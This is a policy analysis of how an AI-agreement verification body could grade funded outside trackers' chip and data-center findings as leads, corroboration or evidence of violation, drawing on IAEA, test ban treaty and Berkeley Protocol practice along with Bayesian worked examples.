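A lead prompts a question, such as why a declaration leaves out a large building. Corroboration supports other evidence that the body already has. Evidence for a finding of violation is what the members rely on when they declare that a state has broken the agreement and perhaps punish it. Each use needs stricter funding and governance than the one before:

| Use | Funding | Governance |
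|---|---|---|
| Lead | Any payer, if the body knows who it is | A named source and a claim specific enough to check |
| Corroboration | No payer with a large stake in this result, and different main payers from those behind the other evidence | Data and methods open to the body, and no payer's veto over publication |
| Finding of violation | Contributions from all members, with nothing extra from the accused state, its rivals or the companies measured | Collection under the body's control, a record of who handled the data, and a chance for the accused state to examine it |

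A verification body can accept leads from almost anyone because checking one may take no more than a letter or a new satellite image. It still needs to know who funded the work behind a lead, since a government could otherwise use friendly researchers to make a flood of accusations against a rival. A finding of violation has the strictest conditions, and no AI measurement organization could meet them today because there is no agreement whose members could jointly fund one.

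### How nuclear inspectors vet outside information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used outside information for decades. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a report to its governing board, explains that most of the agency's information came from its own inspections and from states, which sent it about 700,000 accounting entries a year. The agency also used open sources, including scientific papers, trade data and images from about 20 commercial satellite suppliers. Other governments, organizations and individuals volunteered information too, but the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* describes this as a "very small part" of the total.

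The agency's staff check each item before using it. If a journal article describes experiments with nuclear material, for example, they consider the journal's reputation, look for technical flaws in the results, and decide whether the work is relevant to the state's obligations. If it is, they approach the state, perhaps with a letter or a request to visit. A team of specialists assigned to that state then compares the item with everything else the agency knows, and several layers of reviewers check the team's report.

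The IAEA says some information from third parties has turned out to lack credibility, but it doesn't say how much. Satellite images can also mislead honest analysts. A suspected uranium enrichment plant in Syria was a cotton textile factory, and a hotel in Iran had a round foundation that resembled a reactor's.

Images are most useful where inspectors can't go. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) describes how the IAEA uses them to follow North Korea's nuclear program and prepare for the possible return of inspectors. Elsewhere, the agency uses them to check declarations, plan inspections, watch for changes and look for undeclared activity.

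The agency has also received information from a state with an obvious interest in the result. In 2018, Israel announced that it had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Iran, and it shared material with the IAEA. According to Crisis Group, the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, responded that it "does not take any information at face value." The following year, inspectors took samples at a Tehran warehouse that Israel had publicly identified and found traces of processed uranium. Israel's hostility to Iran was a good reason to doubt the lead, but it did not affect what the samples contained. According to Russia in Global Affairs, two IAEA reports on Iran in 2020 did not directly mention the archive.

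Disputes about fairness continued despite this careful vetting. *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2020) traces a long argument over the agency's practice of assessing a state's nuclear activities as a whole, in which some critics challenged its objectivity.

An AI verification body would find the IAEA's approach harder to follow at first, because it would have few declarations and no inspection records to compare with a tracker's claims. Its reliance on outsiders would be greatest in this early period, when checking their claims would also be hardest. The IAEA has a milder version of this problem with states that have little or no nuclear material, where it receives few reports and relies more on other states and open sources.

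### The test ban treaty's certified stations

The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) is stricter about which information counts. It created a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles from nuclear explosions. The network already operates, although the treaty has not entered into force. Nobody has carried out a real inspection under the treaty, but its organization's preparatory commission has rehearsed inspections in large field exercises, including in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

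States own and run the stations on their territory, under the authority of the treaty organization's technical staff. The organization pays most of the costs of the primary stations. A state that pays to build or upgrade one can deduct the cost from its dues, up to half of what it owes in any year. The treaty therefore accepts measurements from equipment that an interested government owns, but requires the equipment to meet common standards and the data to be authenticated.

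A state can also ask the staff to certify one of its other monitoring stations, at its own expense. Members can then use the station's data to clarify a suspicious event or consider a request for an inspection. This is the treaty's closest equivalent to an outside tracker. Certification establishes that the equipment works and that nobody has altered its data, but it does not require the owner to be neutral. An AI agreement could certify a tracker's method of measuring data centers in the same way, though a chip estimate built from confidential interviews would have no comparable equipment to test.

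A request for an inspection must be based on data from the network, information from "national technical means," or both. These means are a state's own tools for monitoring other states, such as satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. A private group's analysis can't be the basis for a request, although a government could use one to decide where to point its satellites.

Some states objected to this rule during the negotiations. They expected the states with the best equipment to use it in a discriminatory way, according to *Article IV*, a US analysis of the treaty posted by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States insisted that such information was legitimate, and the final text allows it. But at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection, so a state with good satellites can't order one alone.

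The treaty's staff collect and analyze data but have no power to declare whether a state has complied. The member states make that judgment. Any member can obtain the raw data and the techniques used to process them, so a state that distrusts the staff can repeat their analysis.

### The Berkeley Protocol and circular reporting

Human rights investigators face a similar problem when their evidence comes from strangers' videos and social media posts. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published by the United Nations human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, tells them to check three things:

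- The source: who made the item, how credible they are, who funds them, and whether they have ties to the parties.
- The file: whether anyone has altered it, and whether its hidden data, such as the time of creation, are consistent with the claim.
- The content: whether landmarks and shadows fit the claimed place and time, and whether other evidence supports it.

Investigators should also keep an untouched original and record everyone who handles it. These steps would work well for a photograph of a suspected data center, but would help less with an estimate of how many chips a country has, which has no visual details to check and may combine hundreds of documents with an analyst's judgment. The protocol lists funding among the things to examine but gives no rule for how much to discount a source because of it.

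The protocol also warns about circular reporting, in which accounts that seem independent repeat one source. AI measurement is vulnerable to this because few organizations can see chip orders or buy large numbers of satellite images. A government report, a newspaper and a tracker could all cite the same analyst. Sarma and colleagues note a related problem in AI forecasting, where forecasters and AI developers share social networks and incentives that can lead them to make the same mistakes.

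### How much a shared source or a conflict matters

Probability theory shows how much weight circular reporting can take away. Suppose a verification body thinks there is a 5% chance that a state has broken an agreement, which is odds of 1 to 19. A tracker reports violations in 60% of cases where there is one and raises a false alarm in 15% of cases where there isn't. Its report is therefore four times likelier if the state has cheated (60 ÷ 15). This number is called the likelihood ratio, and the body can update its odds by multiplying:

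new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Evidence | Multiply 1/19 by | New odds | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two independent reports | 4 × 4 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| Two reports based on the same analyst's data | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| One report whose false-alarm rate a conflict of interest has doubled | 2 | 2 to 19 | 10% |

After one report, the probability of a violation would be only about one in six. Out of 100 such cases, about 5 would be violations, and the tracker would report 3 of them. It would also raise about 14 false alarms among the other 95, so about 3 of its 17 reports would be right.

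The third row assumes that the second report adds nothing. If the second team had checked the analyst's calculation, its agreement might add some evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for that check would raise the probability to 24%, still far below the 46% for two independent reports.

A conflict of interest can also make a tracker miss violations. Suppose a tracker that depends on the suspected state reports only 30% of violations, with the same 15% rate of false alarms. If it reports nothing, the probability of a violation falls only from 5% to 4.2%, whereas it would fall to 2.4% if the original tracker reported nothing. The dependent tracker's lack of a report is therefore only weak evidence of compliance.

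Nobody has measured these rates for AI trackers, and an accused state would also dispute the body's initial estimate of the chance of a violation. If that estimate were 1%, two independent reports would raise it to only 14%.

Even at 46%, a violation would be less likely than not, so these reports could justify an inspection but not a finding of violation. Suppose inspectors then found undeclared chips, and this was 50 times more likely if there had been a violation than if there had not. The probability of a violation would rise from 46% to 98%, or from 10% to 84% if the body had started with only the conflicted report. When a state admits inspectors, their results can therefore matter far more than who funded the report that prompted the inspection.

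### What AI verification proposals ask of outsiders

Recent proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly use outside information as leads. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using news reports, social media posts and satellite images to find suspect data centers, which inspectors could then visit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue more generally that physical access can often replace verification technology that doesn't exist yet. If inspectors will check a site, it matters less who first pointed to it.

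Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six would use satellites to look for hidden chips and five would protect whistleblowers. Their comparison covers eight types of measure, and none is a published count by an outside organization. Trackers would have to contribute through one of these types, for example by analyzing satellite images, and the agreement might then contain no rule about their funding.

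*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on public signs that people are losing control of AI systems, describes open-source monitoring as the part of the work that people outside intelligence agencies and leading laboratories can do. It argues that wide participation would catch signals no central institution could monitor alone and would support democratic accountability. Both benefits depend on the participants having different sources and interests. Fifty groups using one company's data would catch little more than one group would. According to the paper, open sources also can't replace satellite tracking of computing clusters or monitoring of energy use.

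*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes less trust. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort and promise not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Each could then rely on its own evidence. Smaller members without such capabilities would have to trust one of the two or find other evidence, so outside trackers could be especially useful to them.

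### The accused state's objection

Suppose a verification body asked China about the 420,000-chip gap between Epoch AI's estimate and the hypothetical declaration described at the start. China could reply that the best-known trackers are Western. All 13 organizations that Epoch AI lists as clients or collaborators are based in the United States, Britain or the European Union, including government bodies in Britain and the EU. Epoch AI's main donor has ties to people who helped finance Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Washington would accept a count of American chips from a Beijing group with the same profile.

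The objection would be hardest to answer if it concerned uneven coverage. Suppose two countries each have ten undeclared data centers, and trackers have the money to find 80% of those in one country but only 20% in the other. The published record would show eight violations in the first country and two in the second, though both had cheated equally.

Objecting to a tracker's funding is a weaker answer when the claim is about a particular place, because inspectors can check the place. If a tracker gives the coordinates of an alleged undeclared data center and the building is actually a warehouse, the accused state can show it to inspectors, regardless of who funds the tracker. Refusing an inspection isn't proof of guilt, because the building might hold military secrets, and the test ban treaty lets states protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. But a state that discusses only the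 tracker's funding hasn't answered the claim about the building.

A national total such as 1.12 million chips is harder for China or the tracker to settle, because opening one building or publishing one photograph would not be enough. The body should therefore ask trackers to break a total into claims about particular sites, companies or shipments before it asks a state to respond.

### The dispute over the UN scientific panel

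Giving the work to an international organization would not automatically answer the objection. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses research and does not check whether states comply with agreements. After the panel published its preliminary report in 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it had not shown how it would remain independent of either states or industry.

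Member states appoint the panel's experts from the secretary-general's shortlist, and the panel times its reports for a political meeting. The panel names its funders: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. It does not publish the amounts, the conditions or its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture.

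The critics recommend that the panel have a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules for recusal, and pooled funding that no government can direct toward a particular result. They also want it to publish disagreements among its experts. A verification body should publish its experts' disagreements too, because an accused state could exploit one that was kept private and later came out. Virginia Dignum, one of the critics, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article disclosed receiving money from the Omidyar Network.

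Their most useful criticism for a verification body is that the panel relies heavily on figures from developers and organizations close to them, even though it warns that developers often assess their own systems. A company's score is not independent just because a UN report repeats it, so the verification body would have to trace such figures to their origin, as it would if they appeared in a newspaper.

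Governments approve the best-known summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. If an AI verification body worked this way, a state accused of cheating could help edit the findings against it. Governments could vote on penalties, but they shouldn't approve the wording of a technical assessment.

### Remedies and their limits

Mixed funding would make it harder to say that a tracker worked for one side, but only if the money came from both sides. If China paid half, it could badly weaken the tracker by withdrawing its funding, unless the tracker had a large reserve.

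Parallel trackers in rival states could be more convincing, because their biases might point in opposite directions. Suppose China declared that it had 700,000 chips, a Chinese tracker estimated 800,000, and a Western tracker estimated 1.12 million. The body could not tell which estimate was closer, but it would have a strong reason to investigate, because even the tracker with an incentive to give a low number would have exceeded the declaration by 100,000. However, the Chinese tracker might not be free to publish such a number, and a Western tracker with a sensitive government contract could face similar pressure. Both trackers might also depend on the same sales data from Nvidia.

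Open data would let an accused state recompute a finding instead of arguing about the tracker's motives. This would work best if the tracker published its images, documents and assumptions along with the result. However, satellite companies often restrict the sharing of their images, and industry analysts sell the data they would have to release. Recomputing a finding also can't reveal a false document or a site that nobody photographed, and a public map, like SemiAnalysis' data, could help a cheating state find gaps in coverage.

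Assessed contributions, which all members must pay according to a formula, would come closest to removing the payer's influence. On the United Nations' current scale, the United States owes 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If an AI agreement used those shares, a measurement program costing $20 million a year, four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025, would cost the United States $4.4 million and China about $4 million. Both could easily afford that. But a state can pay late or vote to cut the budget, and the program would lose about a fifth of its income without China's contribution. Members would also have to prevent the largest payers from choosing which countries to examine.

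None of these remedies works well alone. For the most important measurements, assessed contributions could pay for two teams in rival states, each able to recompute the other's results. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend dividing the validation of AI forecasts among universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships. For other measurements, the body would still receive findings that fell short of this standard and would need a consistent way to sort them.

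### An admission procedure

A verification body could put each outside finding through six steps:

1. Disclosure. The source completes the disclosure form described earlier. If it refuses, the body can use the finding only as a lead.
2. Upstream check. Staff trace each important number to its origin. Findings that share an origin count as one.
3. Recomputation. People with no tie to the source repeat the calculation, vary its main assumptions, and where possible repeat the measurement with different data.
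4. Right of reply. The accused state sees the claim and as much of the evidence as the body can safely show it, and answers by a deadline.
5. Grading. A panel that includes experts from rival states grades the finding as a lead, corroboration or evidence for a finding of violation. Members with a conflict withdraw, and the panel publishes any dissent.
6. Yearly review. The body checks for new funders, owners and clients, compares the source's past claims with what inspectors found, and changes the grade if necessary.

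The panel should grade claims rather than organizations, because a tracker could be excellent at locating large buildings but poor at guessing what is inside them. *Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* proposes a code of ethics for both nongovernmental groups and verification organizations. Such a code could supplement the six steps but could not replace the checks.

Giving a state the right to reply also warns it, and a guilty state could use the time to move chips or delete records. The test ban treaty gives a state 72 hours to respond to an inspection request, and the executive council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. FAS explains that the two processes run in parallel so that short-lived traces of an explosion don't disappear while states talk. An AI verification body could similarly order new satellite images and prepare an inspection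 before contacting the state.

#### A satellite-based data center count

Suppose a tracker reports that a data center has about 120 megawatts of power capacity, based on the cooling equipment visible from above. That is enough for roughly 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the state has declared 60,000.

The tracker's disclosure form lists a foundation grant for mapping data centers and shares in AI companies. Staff learn that the images came from one American company, so they buy new images from a supplier in another country. A second team finds the same equipment but thinks the power estimate could be off by 25% in either direction. Even the low end, 90 megawatts, could power 90,000 chips.

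The state replies that half the building is empty. Neither team can disprove this, because their images show how much equipment the site could support but not how many chips are inside. The panel grades the building's location and approximate capacity as corroboration, since two teams have confirmed them from different images. It grades the claim about 60,000 undeclared chips as a lead, which is enough to ask the state for electricity records or a visit.

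#### A paid chip estimate

Suppose an industry analysis firm reports that companies in a state hold 900,000 advanced chips, rather than the 700,000 declared. The firm's clients include a chip seller, and the firm's founder has invested in a cloud company that competes with companies in that state. The firm gives its clients' names only to the verification body. A second firm has published a similar estimate.

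The upstream check shows that both firms used production figures from the same supplier, so the body counts their estimates as one report. Both firms started with 3 million chips produced and assumed that 30% of them, or 900,000, had reached the state. If the share were 25%, the total would be 750,000, and the difference from the declaration would fall from 200,000 to 50,000. The 30% figure came from interviews with people the analyst won't name.

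The state therefore can't examine the assumption behind most of the accusation, and the body can't reproduce it. The panel should grade the estimate as a lead, even if the analyst has a good record of forecasting sales. The estimate could become corroboration if the analyst let the body's staff read the interview notes in a secure room and customs records independently supported the 30% figure.

#### Checking the grades later

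The yearly review would show whether the tracker and the analyst deserved their grades. If inspectors followed up 20 of a source's leads and confirmed four, its success rate would be 20%, close to the 17% in the earlier example. To learn how many violations the source had missed, inspectors would also have to visit some sites it had not reported, preferably chosen at random. Without those visits, a source that reported only the most obvious violations would appear more reliable than it was.
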